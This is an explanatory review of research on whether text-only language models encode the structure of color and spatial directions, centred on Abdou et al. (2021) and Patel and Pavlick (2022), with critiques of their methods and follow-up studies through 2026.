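# Color and space in text-only language models: the studies by Abdou et al. (2021) and Patel and Pavlick (2022)

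## The dispute in 2020 and 2021 over what text alone can teach

A language model trained only on text can learn that north and south are opposites, because the two words appear in similar sentences and writers often contrast them. But none of that text gives the model the direction to walk when someone says "go north". The model lacks what researchers call grounding, the link between a word, or a model's internal representation of it, and the thing in the world that the word stands for.

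Two papers from September 2021 examined how much of the world's structure a language model learns from text alone. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how language models arrange color words with how people perceive colors. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, gave models a few directions or colors and tested whether they could work out the rest.

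Ellie Pavlick, who leads the LUNAR Lab at Brown University, worked on both studies. The color study was led from the University of Copenhagen, where its first author, Mostafa Abdou, and its last, Anders Søgaard, were based. Pavlick was one of its six authors, and the others were from Copenhagen, Uppsala and Trento. Roma Patel, also at Brown, wrote the second paper with Pavlick. They submitted it on 29 September 2021, according to AI-SCHOLAR's *Can Language Models Be Grounded In Non-verbal Conceptual Space?*, and presented it at a 2022 conference, which is why citations give the later year.

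### What a text-only model learns

A text-only language model learns to predict words from written text, with no images, sound or action. GPT models predict the next word, while BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in blanked-out words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how next-word models are trained. The model cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "-ing", and turns each into a list of numbers. From these lists it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely in that context. After billions of such adjustments, each word has a list of numbers that works well for prediction. This list is the word's embedding, and it can be pictured as a position in a space with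 very many dimensions.

Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings because they require similar predictions. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan give the example of two sentences about Southern cooking, one mentioning green tomatoes and the other unripe tomatoes. A model that places "green" near "unripe" can apply what it has learned about one word to the other, even if the two never appear in the same sentence.

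They also tested this explanation. They trained a simple embedding model on American fiction and measured how well it predicted people's ratings of colors on scales such as cold to hot. Deleting sentences that contained both a color word and a scale word, such as "red" and "hot", made almost no difference. Deleting sentences that contained go-between words, such as "ice" for blue and cold, made the predictions considerably worse. This second deletion removed 31 percent of the text, but another that removed 80 percent weakened the predictions less, so the loss of text alone can't explain the result.

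Linguists have held since the 1950s that one can infer a word's meaning from the words around it, an idea they call the distributional hypothesis. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the standard worry about this idea by imagining a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every entry leads to more Chinese, so the learner never connects the words to the things they name. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that embeddings improve on the dictionary in one way, because the shape of a symbol is arbitrary, whereas the position of an embedding reflects how people use the word. The dispute was about whether this brings a model any closer to connecting words to the things they name.

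### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The dispute took its modern form in July 2020, when the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a position paper against the growing habit of crediting language models with understanding. They argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning (Bender and Koller, 2020). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation between form and something outside language, such as the actual window that a request to open the window is about. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey, and they define understanding as getting from e to i.

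Their best-known argument is a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

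Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. O has more trouble when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks about B's experience with it. O can send the kind of praise B used to send in reply to similar messages, and A may well be satisfied, but O can't build the catapult. Finally, a bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and O has nothing useful to send. The most important detail for the later experiments is one from early in the story, that O could not pick out the coconut if someone laid a coconut, a rope and a nail in front of it.

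A second thought experiment replaces the octopus with a model that reads all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and must then run a program and give its output. Bender and Koller admit that this test looks ridiculous, and say that is the point, because the code contains no record of what programs do when they run. In their view, more code wouldn't help the model, just as more eavesdropping wouldn't help the octopus.

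There are two claims in the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning. The first follows almost directly from the definition: if meaning is a relation to things outside language, a learner confined to language never observes that relation. The second is a prediction that the learner's replies will eventually reveal what it has not learned. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, for help in an emergency involving a bear, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction has held up poorly. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière listed commonsense reasoning, explaining jokes and writing simple programs among the abilities of models trained only on text. These abilities don't refute the first claim, because a model that replies sensibly about coconuts still hasn't observed one.

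Bender and Koller also conceded that a model such as BERT has probably learned something about meaning, including which words are similar, but they considered similarity a weak reflection of actual meaning. How weak a reflection it is could be measured, and the two later studies built on this concession.

### A mathematical limit

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized part of the argument in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Critics had objected that text contains indirect evidence about meaning, since programmers write checks such as "assert x == 3", which usually hold, and people mostly say things they believe. So Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that can test, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression keeps one value in all the contexts where it is valid, the learner can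 work out which expressions are equivalent by running through all possible strings in a fixed order and grouping each expression with the first string that matches it.

If values can change with context, the learner sometimes fails. The proof uses a family of small programming languages, each with a hidden number m that may be infinite and a function that returns whether n is less than m. If the function has returned true for every n the learner has tried, m might be infinite or might be one more than the largest of them, and any finite number of further true results would leave the same uncertainty.

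This standard is strict, since a single mistake on even an unlikely case counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) uses a looser standard that concerns what speakers mean in a particular situation and allows for degrees of success. It still finds that what is missing is context outside the text.

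In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues thought it far from obvious that foundation models could ever achieve understanding. But they knew of no definitive reason why the models couldn't, and concluded that skepticism about future models might be premature.

### The relations among words and the relations among things

Patel and Pavlick accept that text-only models, by definition, have no grounding. But they cite Merrill and colleagues for the possibility that the relations among words might still mirror the relations among things. Such a correspondence is called an isomorphism, a one-to-one match between two sets that preserves the relations among their members. Here the sets are conceptual spaces, which are sets of related concepts arranged so that similar concepts are closer together.

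In a hypothetical example, red and orange lie 2 units apart in human perception, red and blue 6, and orange and blue 7, while a model's embeddings for the same pairs of words lie 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 apart. When each word is paired with its own color, every distance between colors is ten times the distance between the matching words. If "blue" is instead paired with orange and "orange" with blue, the two closest words no longer correspond to the two closest colors. The model could match the relative distances between colors exactly without ever having had any contact with color.

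Real data won't fit this neatly, so the studies test for an approximate isomorphism. Abdou and colleagues say a complete one is unlikely, because people use color words for much more than labeling colors, and much besides perception affects how they use them.

Patel and Pavlick illustrate the use of a match with a walker lost in the woods. When someone points north, the walker immediately knows where south is. If that person wrongly points east and calls it north, the walker will take west for south, because the inference depends only on how the two directions relate. The relations alone therefore can't show which direction each name refers to, since turning all the names on a compass by 90 degrees leaves every relation among them the same. But they reduce how much the walker has to be told. Once the walker knows north and south, one more pointer settles which side is east. A model whose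 words already had the right arrangement might likewise need only a few examples, while a model without it would need one for every word.

A positive result would also have been more informative than a negative one. Abdou and colleagues note that if models capture the arrangement, then it must be present in text, and learning to predict words must be enough to extract it. A negative result could have meant either that the text lacks the information or that the models miss it.

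None of this directly meets Bender and Koller's demand. O could know exactly how English words relate to one another and still not recognize a coconut. Whether meaning requires that kind of reference at all is a separate dispute. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argued that it does not.

### What people blind from birth know about color

People born blind seem to be in a position much like O's. Philosophers since at least Locke have supposed that such people could have no coherent knowledge of color. Abdou and colleagues cite two studies against this view, one by Saysani and colleagues (2018) on how similar colors are to each other and one by Kim and colleagues (2020) on the colors of objects.

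Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, asked 16 students blind from birth, 16 who had lost their sight later and 16 sighted students to rank all 36 pairs of nine color names by similarity. A statistical procedure turned each group's rankings into distances on a flat map. All three maps formed a color circle, running from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet. The circle for the group blind from birth had only two neighboring pairs in the wrong order, gold with yellow and purple with violet. Most of these students said they had not thought of a rainbow or color wheel while ranking. They recalled learning about colors from talk about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

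The group result somewhat overstates how well individuals did. The flat map accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the sighted students' rankings but only 44 percent in those of the early blind, who differed more from one another. In an earlier test of six blind adults, Shepard and Cooper had found little beyond a cluster of warm colors and a cluster of cool ones. Their later paper, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, places every totally blind participant outside the range of people with normal color vision. It seems that language can convey the color circle, but less reliably than eyesight does.

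The evidence on objects is more mixed than the short citation suggests. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the published version of the work by Kim and colleagues, which compared 20 adults blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as the common color of a banana, while nearly all the sighted participants did. But the two groups reasoned similarly about which objects would share a color. Both expected this of two strawberries or two stop signs, but much less of two books, and both extended the pattern to invented objects from an imaginary island.

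Marmor's blind students knew how color names relate to one another, but she expected that they could not point to the colors the names refer to if they suddenly gained sight. O likewise cannot connect the word "coconut" to the object. Still, few people would conclude that the students attach no meaning to "red", which is some reason to doubt that reference is all there is to meaning.

Unlike a language model, though, blind people have a body, other senses and a lifetime of conversation with people who respond to them. They know what heat is when they learn that red goes with it. The reanalysis by van Paridon and Lupyan helps address this difference because their embedding model was trained only on fiction. They took ratings that Saysani and colleagues had collected from 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, added 130 more sighted participants, and tested how well the embeddings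 predicted where people put each color on scales such as cold to hot or calm to angry. The standardized effect was 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people, with overlapping margins of error. So text alone carries some of what both groups associate with colors. But linking red with heat is very different from placing orange between red and yellow, which is the kind of finer ordering Abdou and colleagues set out to find.

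## Color words compared with color perception, from 2021

To test whether text contains information about how colors are arranged in human perception, Abdou and colleagues used color-naming data that Lindsey and Brown had published in 2014. In that study, 51 speakers of American English named 330 Munsell chips, a standard set of color samples. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a color space whose three dimensions run from dark to light, green to red, and blue to yellow. The distance between two colors in CIELAB approximates how different they look to people.

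Abdou's team kept only single-word names and dropped the ones people had rarely used for the chips, such as "puke", "dew" and "seafoam". That left 18 words, including "gray", "turquoise" and "maroon". Each word's position in CIELAB is the average position of the chips people gave that name.

The embeddings came from BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These models process text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a new embedding for every word. The team tested all the layers with the color word alone, in random sentences, and in controlled sentences, which reduced the differences in context between color words.

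Abdou et al. also tried much simpler methods. One uses word counts to find which words appear near each color word more often than chance would predict. Another, fastText, gives each word the same embedding in every sentence. If these methods did as well as the language models, the arrangement of colors would be fairly easy to extract from text.

### Comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether colors that look similar also have names with similar embeddings. The similarity of two names is the correlation between their embeddings. The similarity of two colors comes from their distance in CIELAB:

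similarity = exp(−0.001 × distance²)

Colors 20 units apart get a similarity of about 0.67, those 50 units apart about 0.08, and those 100 units apart about 0.00005. The formula reflects an assumption from psychology that beyond a certain distance two colors look entirely different, so moving them further apart doesn't make them look any more different.

The final score, Kendall's tau, depends only on the order of the similarities. It is the share of comparisons, such as whether violet is closer to purple than to olive, on which the embeddings and CIELAB agree, minus the share on which they disagree. A score of 0.24 means that, ties aside, about 62 comparisons in 100 agree and 38 disagree, while chance would give 50 of each. The formula never changes which of two distances is larger, so it doesn't affect this score. Misordering two colors that are both far from a third lowers the score as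 much as misordering two that are close to it, even though people might see little difference between the two larger distances.

The table gives the score of each model's best layer, with the average over all its layers in parentheses.

| Model | Word alone | Random sentences | Controlled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.16 (0.01) | 0.26 (0.20) | 0.24 (0.19) |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.19 (0.14) |
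| ELECTRA | 0.13 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.19) | 0.23 (0.16) |

FastText scored 0.23, and the best of three versions of the co-occurrence counts scored 0.17. When the team shuffled the positions of the colors, no score differed significantly from zero, so the match is unlikely to result from having only 18 words.

Abdou and colleagues conclude that embeddings from language models matched CIELAB more closely than those based on simple co-occurrence. But BERT's lead over fastText amounts to one or two comparisons in 100, and Abdou and colleagues tested whether each score differed from zero, not whether the models differed from fastText. The comparison also favors the language models because it uses each one's best layer, while fastText has only one embedding per word. When scores are averaged over layers, all three language models score below fastText in every setting.

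RoBERTa's 0.33 is the highest score in the table, but it doesn't represent the model well. It comes from the setting where color words are given without a sentence. The average over layers in that setting is close to zero, and RoBERTa's training data probably never included a color word on its own. When the words are in sentences, even RoBERTa's best layer scores lower than fastText.

Larger models did better. In controlled sentences, the best layer scored 0.08 in the smallest version of BERT, 0.16 in BERT-base, and 0.24 in the version used for the main results. So text carries some of the arrangement of colors, but a language model has to be fairly large to recover as much of it as fastText does.

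### What the linear mapping measures

In its other test, the team fitted a linear mapping, a linear function that predicts a chip's position in CIELAB from its embedding. Chips have no embeddings of their own, so the team gave each chip a weighted average of the embeddings of its names. If 30 people call a chip "blue" and 21 call it "turquoise", its embedding is 30/51 of the embedding for "blue" plus 21/51 of the one for "turquoise". The team fitted the function on five-sixths of the chips and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different sixth each time until every chip had been tested.

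A flexible mapping might fit almost anything, so Abdou et al. also ran a control in which they randomly swapped the chips' CIELAB positions. Selectivity is the share of variation that the mapping explains with the true positions, minus the share it explains with the swapped ones. In controlled sentences, the best layers reached a selectivity of 0.76 for BERT, 0.77 for RoBERTa and 0.78 for ELECTRA, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler methods.

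The method gives a reason to doubt these numbers, though they look much stronger than the RSA scores. Every chip's embedding is a mixture of the same 18 word embeddings. If those 18 are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear function can map each word to any color. It can map "blue" to a typical blue and "turquoise" to a typical turquoise, and the chip in the example will then fall 21/51 of the way from the first to the second. That is a good prediction, but it comes from the 51 people who named the chips. Eighteen random lists of several hundred numbers would almost certainly be linearly independent too, so random embeddings could also predict the colors of chips that weren't used to fit the function.

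The shuffled control doesn't rule this out. Swapping the chips' positions breaks the link between colors and names as well as the link between colors and embeddings, so random embeddings would do well with the true positions and badly with the swapped ones, as BERT's do. A better control, which the published baselines don't include, would leave the chips in place and give the words random embeddings.

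The published results fit this explanation. With color words alone as input, BERT's RSA score averaged 0.01 across layers, but its selectivity averaged 0.73. Between the smallest BERT and BERT-base, the best RSA score doubled, while the best selectivity rose only from 0.73 to 0.74. The embeddings may still make some difference, because the fitting method penalizes large weights, which makes some arrangements easier to use than others. But a selectivity of 0.76 is weak evidence that BERT has learned how colors relate.

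RSA avoids the problem because it compares the word embeddings directly with one another. The naming data only determines each word's position in CIELAB. Random embeddings would put "violet" nearer to "purple" than to "olive" only by chance, and RSA fits no function that could rearrange them.

A linear mapping can also avoid the problem if each color name has its own embedding. Xu and Chung, in *The Shades of Meaning*, a student project at Stanford, fitted one to about 2,000 names and tested it on names it had not seen. Embeddings from Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, explained 60 percent of the variation in color when the names appeared in sentences. With shuffled embeddings, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average color. The embeddings therefore carry information about color, although many names probably share a word such as "yellow", which makes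 the colors of unseen names easier to predict. GloVe, an older method with one fixed embedding per word, also explained 60 percent, and only Llama-3-70B, the largest model they tried, did better.

### Warm colors and fixed phrases

The models' representations of warm colors such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better on average than those of cool colors such as blue and green. Gibson and colleagues had reported in 2017 that, across languages, a listener needs fewer guesses to identify a warm color from its name. They suggested that the objects people care about tend to be warm-colored, while backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this difference is reflected in text and that the models learn it from there.

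Abdou et al. confirmed the advantage for warm colors with the linear mapping, though, where the naming data alone could produce it. If people call a wide range of chips "green", those chips get nearly the same embedding and the mapping can't tell them apart. The RSA scores of individual words were also higher for warm colors, which is better evidence, but violet and purple were among the best matches too.

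Words that often appear in fixed phrases matched color perception less well. Phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death" use color words mostly as metaphors, so they give little information about how red or black things look. Words that describe a wider variety of nouns matched better. How often a word appeared in plain statements such as "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference, even though such statements seem to be the most direct evidence of color in text. All these patterns are tentative because they are based on only 18 words.

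In preliminary tests, VisualBERT and VideoBERT, which were trained on images or video as well as text, did about as well as the text-only models. A lack of visual training may therefore not explain the low scores, though these two models may also have made little use of the visual data when representing color words.

### The colors of objects

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested whether language models associate objects with their typical colors. A model can do this without representing yellow as closer to orange than to blue. The researchers asked online workers how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 basic colors, then had GPT-2, RoBERTa and a third text-only model, ALBERT, complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...".

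Text is a misleading source on the colors of objects because people rarely state the obvious. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". The models' answers correlated at 0.63 on average with how often the colors and objects appeared together in text, but only at 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, did better than the text-only models after the team trained a small classifier on top of each. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits a model's understanding of language.

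A year later, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the same test on much larger models, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3. For objects with one typical color, such as carrots, the most frequent color in text was right 44 percent of the time, and RoBERTa was right 43 percent of the time. Given five solved examples, the largest GPT-3 reached 82 percent and the largest PaLM 81 percent. Their answers across all the objects also followed the human ratings more closely than the text frequencies. These results suggest that the earlier models did poorly largely because they were small, rather than because they learned only from text.

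The frequencies cover only color words that appear just before the object, so the larger models may have learned from longer passages that mention the usual color. Liu and colleagues also point out that a model could pass this test by linking each object to a color word without knowing where the colors lie relative to each other.

### From single words to descriptions

People also use longer and more unusual names for colors than the 18 words from 2021. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) collected about 950,000 color names from a website where anyone can name a color. They scored the names for concreteness, with "red pine brown" rated concrete and "mysterious skyscape" abstract, and separately for subjectivity. They then compared embeddings from BERT, RoBERTa and T5 with the colors, again using RSA and a linear mapping.

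The match was low, and it fell as the names became more subjective. FastText was again hard to beat. Part of the drop may have little to do with the models, because the 2021 study averaged the choices of 51 people, while here the correct answer is the color one user attached to a name. Even a sighted person could not know exactly which color a stranger had in mind for "mysterious skyscape".

The same models did surprisingly well at comparing color names. The researchers showed them solved examples and then a sentence with a gap, such as "rotten meat red is ... than ripe red pepper" (answer: "darker"). The models often ranked the right word first out of 81 comparatives, even for subjective names. Favoring common words such as "darker" and "lighter" could explain some of this, but the models may also be able to use relations between colors that a comparison of whole embeddings barely detects.

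Models still get the direction of a difference right more easily than its size. In *ColorRef* (2026), Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues asked a newer model, Qwen3-14B, to make colors redder by changing their CIELAB coordinates. The model typically moved a color by about 1 unit for "a little" redder, 7 for "somewhat" and 76 for "much". The order is right, but the change for "much" is often far too large to be useful.

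### Newer models and more languages

In October 2026, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo returned to the question in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They tested six newer models, one of which had also learned from images. They used about 8,500 mostly plain descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and about 21,000 that were more creative, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages. They also used 122 Munsell chips.

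For the descriptions, alignment with CIELAB ranged only from 0.0 to 0.2. It peaked in the early to middle layers, then fell by about 80 percent by the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next word. In a test on small samples of English descriptions, alignment peaked at layer 0 for three of the five text-only models, before the model has processed any context. Embeddings at layer 0 are much like fastText's, since each piece of a word has the same embedding wherever it appears. This fits the small gap between BERT and fastText in 2021, and suggests that most of the match comes from the words that typically appear near a color word.

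The new scores aren't on the same scale as those from 2021, so they don't necessarily show a weaker match. Loyola and colleagues used centered kernel alignment, which compares the sizes of similarities and not just their order. A score of 0.2 on this measure and a Kendall's tau of 0.24 could describe equally good or very different matches. Both are far below the 0.76 for BERT's linear mapping, which is the 2021 figure that makes the contrast look largest but is probably the least informative.

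The Munsell chips scored higher than the descriptions, but much of that advantage came from sample size. There were only 122 chips, compared with more than 4,000 English descriptions. When the researchers cut the English set to 122, its peak scores were between 0.20 and 0.26, and most of the gap disappeared. The chips' scores still held up better in the later layers.

Whether a description contained a basic color word made a larger difference. English descriptions with one, such as "bright red", reached peaks of 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", stayed at 0.10 or below. The 2021 study used only single, common color words, so it tested the part of the vocabulary where the match is strongest. In the 2023 study, a linear mapping scored almost the same for names with a color word (0.40) as for names without one (0.38). The results may differ because a fitted mapping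 can pick out the few dimensions that help predict color, while kernel alignment also counts everything else the embeddings represent.

The models can contain information about color even when their overall alignment is weak. A linear classifier using one layer of Mistral-7B could tell warm colors from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy. Loyola and colleagues say that alignment predicts how well a layer does on such tasks, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they checked were significant.

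The models' color arrangements also matched each other across languages more closely than they matched CIELAB. At layer 0, the alignment between languages averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 in most models, though it declined in later layers. The researchers conclude that the models have learned regularities in how languages talk about color rather than the structure of color perception. But CIELAB is only one description of that structure. Igali and Shamoi note in *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) that it represents the distance between colors but not the overlapping categories people sort them into. A model could follow those categories fairly well and still score poorly against CIELAB.

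The five text-only models in the October study have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Within the BERT family, larger models matched color perception better, and in Xu and Chung's test the largest model was the one that beat GloVe. The October scores may therefore understate what the leading models have learned about color from text.

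## Teaching a model a few directions and colors, from 2022

A model may arrange its direction and color words correctly and still be unable to use the arrangement. Patel and Pavlick tested whether models could use it. They used few-shot prompting, which means putting solved examples in the model's input and asking for the next answer. The examples don't change the model, so it has to combine them with what it has already learned from text.

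The models accept only text, so Patel and Pavlick represented directions as grids of zeros with a single 1, each followed by the word for where the 1 is. A shortened prompt with one solved example would look roughly like this:

```
World:
0 0 1
0 0 0
0 0 0
Answer: northeast

World:
0 0 0
0 0 0
0 1 0
Answer:
```

The correct continuation is "south". The real prompts had 20 solved examples, on grids of up to eight rows and eight columns. Some prompts used the eight compass directions, and others used six spatial terms: left, right, up, down, top and bottom. For colors, an RGB code replaced the grid. The code gives the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255, so (255, 0, 0) goes with "red". The 367 color names ranged from "violet" to "deep carrot orange".

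Patel and Pavlick tested four sizes of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion. In the test on unseen grids, the prompt had examples of every direction, and the model had to name the position of the 1 in a new grid. In the test on unseen concepts, the prompt left out the words the model would need. For example, the prompt might include only north, east and northeast, and the model would then have to identify south, west and southwest. The color prompts included six primary and secondary colors plus 57 others close to one of them, such as shades of red, and the model was tested on the remaining colors.

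### Rotated and random worlds

A model could also do well from memory, since web pages often list RGB codes next to color names and GPT-3 was trained on a great many web pages. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick used a rotated world, in which the names move to new points but keep their relations to one another, just as the lost walker who is told that east is "north" takes west for south. They turned the compass by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, swapped pairs such as left and right, and rotated the colors around an axis in RGB space. In the random world, they assigned the names to points at random, so north and south might end up side by side.

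A model that relies on memory should do well in the true world and badly in the rotated and random worlds. A model that uses the relations should do about as well in the rotated world as in the true one, but badly in the random world, where those relations no longer hold.

GPT-3's scores fit the second pattern. The table shows how often its top answer was right and, in parentheses, how often any of its top three answers was right. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen direction or color name would be right.

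| Test | True world | Rotated world | Random world | Random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen grids, spatial terms | 0.45 (0.76) | 0.44 (0.75) | 0.16 (0.19) | 0.16 |
| Unseen grids, compass | 0.43 (0.88) | 0.46 (0.76) | 0.18 (0.21) | 0.13 |
| Unseen concepts, spatial terms | 0.28 (0.64) | 0.27 (0.65) | 0.13 (0.21) | 0.16 |
| Unseen concepts, compass | 0.30 (0.60) | 0.29 (0.61) | 0.08 (0.09) | 0.13 |
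| Unseen concepts, colors | 0.23 (0.34) | 0.21 (0.36) | 0.11 (0.13) | 0.00 |

The GPT-2 models scored only 0.08 to 0.14 on directions in the true world, which is no better than guessing, and 0.06 to 0.11 on colors. Only 53 percent of the smallest model's answers were directions or colors at all, compared with 98 percent for GPT-3. The study included no model between 1.5 and 175 billion parameters, so it can't show how large a model has to be to do well on these tasks.

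The top-3 scores of 0.64 for spatial terms and 0.60 for compass directions beat chance by less than the last column suggests, because three different random guesses would include the right spatial term half the time and the right compass direction 38 percent of the time. The top-1 scores for spatial terms, however, may be too low. In one of the paper's examples, a 1 in the top left corner is labeled "left", although "top" or "up" would describe it equally well.

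### Navy blue and the nearest example

GPT-3's accuracy on colors is given as over 40 percent in the paper's text but 0.23 in the main table. The higher figure matches an easier version of the test in the appendix, where GPT-3 scored 0.42 in the true world, 0.41 in the rotated world and 0.14 in the random one. Most of the examples in that version are colors from all over RGB space instead of shades of a single color, so the prompt is more likely to include a color similar to the test color.

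Both figures also rely on a lenient scoring rule, substring match, which accepts part of a name. "Red" or "tuscan red" counts as correct for "deep tuscan red", but "deep red" doesn't. Under exact match, which accepts only the full name, the 0.42 falls to 0.19.

Patel and Pavlick use navy blue to illustrate the harder version, with a prompt made up mostly of reds. But every color prompt includes "blue" because it is a primary color. In RGB space, blue is 127 units from the usual code for navy blue, (0, 0, 128), while red is 285 units away. The shades of red in the prompt are all within 150 units of red, so they are all at least 135 units from navy blue. A model could get full credit under substring match by copying the name of the nearest example, "blue", without knowing what "navy" means or even that "blue" is a color.

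The rotated world doesn't rule out copying, because rotation preserves distances. After rotation, navy blue is still 127 units from blue. In the random world, the nearest example could have any name, so copying would rarely work. Copying would therefore produce the same pattern as knowing how colors relate, with similar scores in the true and rotated worlds and a lower score in the random world. This is an inference from the method. Patel and Pavlick didn't test a program that always copied the nearest example, which would have been a useful baseline. They compared GPT-3 only with random words and with BERT, which did poorly.

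Patel and Pavlick also measured how far the answers were from the right color. GPT-3's answers were 96 units away on average, compared with 175 for a random color name. String matching can be too strict, since it gives no credit for calling dark red "wine", which is only 77 units away. But copying the nearest example would also keep the errors fairly small.

Exact match should show whether the model is copying, because the full name "navy blue" isn't in the prompt. On the harder version, GPT-3's exact-match score was 0.19 in the true world, 0.20 in the rotated world and 0.08 in the random world. The first two scores would be strong evidence against copying if the third were below 0.01, as it should be when nothing connects the roughly 300 remaining names to their codes. Perhaps some test colors were also in the prompt, or the scoring was looser than the paper describes. Without an explanation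 for the 0.08, the other two scores are hard to trust.

### Why the missing directions are better evidence

GPT-3 sometimes correctly named directions that weren't in the prompt, which it couldn't have done by copying. If the prompt contains only north, east and northeast, GPT-3 has to supply "south" itself for a 1 at the bottom of the grid. Guessing any unused direction would work as well in the random world as in the others, but GPT-3 scored 0.30 in the true world, 0.29 in the rotated one and 0.08 in the random one. It seems to have used the relations between directions at least some of the time.

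GPT-3 did not combine directions by itself. When the prompt showed only north, south, east and west, it scored 0.12 on compounds such as northeast, compared with 0.10 in the random world. It did better when the examples included a compound, so it may have failed partly because nothing in the prompt showed that compounds were allowed. Answering "north" for "northeast" evidently earned no credit, because otherwise choosing randomly among the four names in the prompt would have scored about 0.5.

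The scores for missing directions are much lower under exact match, at 0.09 for spatial terms and 0.10 for the compass, which is worse than guessing. Some of this drop may come from the format of the answers, since exact match rejects a correct word with extra text around it. But on unseen grids, where the same problem could arise, exact match lowered the scores only from 0.45 to 0.39 and from 0.43 to 0.38. The same proportional drop for missing directions would have left about 0.24 and 0.27. So format probably explains only a small part of the drop, unless GPT-3 added more text when the word it needed wasn't in the prompt. The exact-match scores are still about twice those in the random world (0.04 and 0.05), but they are too low to show a reliable ability.

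### Applying a changed compass

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built on this study but stated the directions and asked models to apply them, rather than having models infer them from examples. Each question described a room with three objects in different directions and asked for their coordinates. By default, east was (1, 0) and north was (0, −1), because much graphics software counts downward from the top of the screen. In other versions, the researchers swapped two directions, rotated all four or shuffled them. An answer counted as correct only if all three objects were in the right place, which guessing would achieve about 17 percent of the time.

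With prompts to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98 percent of the default rooms right and 71 percent with north and south swapped, but only 9 to 24 percent with the directions rotated. It could list the rotated directions perfectly, so it had understood the instructions. Wu and colleagues concluded that its skill depended partly on the usual conditions. They suggest that swapping north and south lowered accuracy less because some plotting software counts upward, so the training text may have included that version.

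In the 2022 study, by contrast, rotation made almost no difference to GPT-3. But GPT-3 was given solved examples from the rotated world, while GPT-4 had only a description of it. Examples can help a lot. When GPT-4 was tested on addition in base 9, giving it 16 examples raised its score from 39 to 88 percent. GPT-3's score also had less room to fall, since it was low even without rotation. Not every model failed the way GPT-4 did. Google's PaLM-2 got 91 percent right when the directions were turned by 180 degrees, compared with 84 percent by default, but only 38 percent when they were turned by 90 or 270.

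These results are for models from early 2023, and scores on ordinary compass questions have risen quickly since. For *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) wrote 5,760 questions, such as where the lake is for someone walking south along its east shore. The best model answered 60 percent correctly. When Cohn and Blackwell (2025) repeated the test with newer models, OpenAI's o1 reached 92 percent. Nearly every model still found compound directions harder than the four main ones, as GPT-3 had. Most of o1's errors were on one of the six question types, which asks which direction a road is in, and the researchers admit that its wording could be better. Because the six types have equal numbers of questions, o1 must have answered about 99 percent of the others correctly.

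Cohn and Blackwell (2026), in *QSTRBench*, later tested how directions combine. For example, if x is north of y and y is east of z, then x is northeast of z. Some questions replace the direction names with invented words, so a model has to work from the definitions it is given. Only GPT-5.2, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the compass questions correctly, but almost all the models got every pair of opposites right. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that opposites are common in training data.

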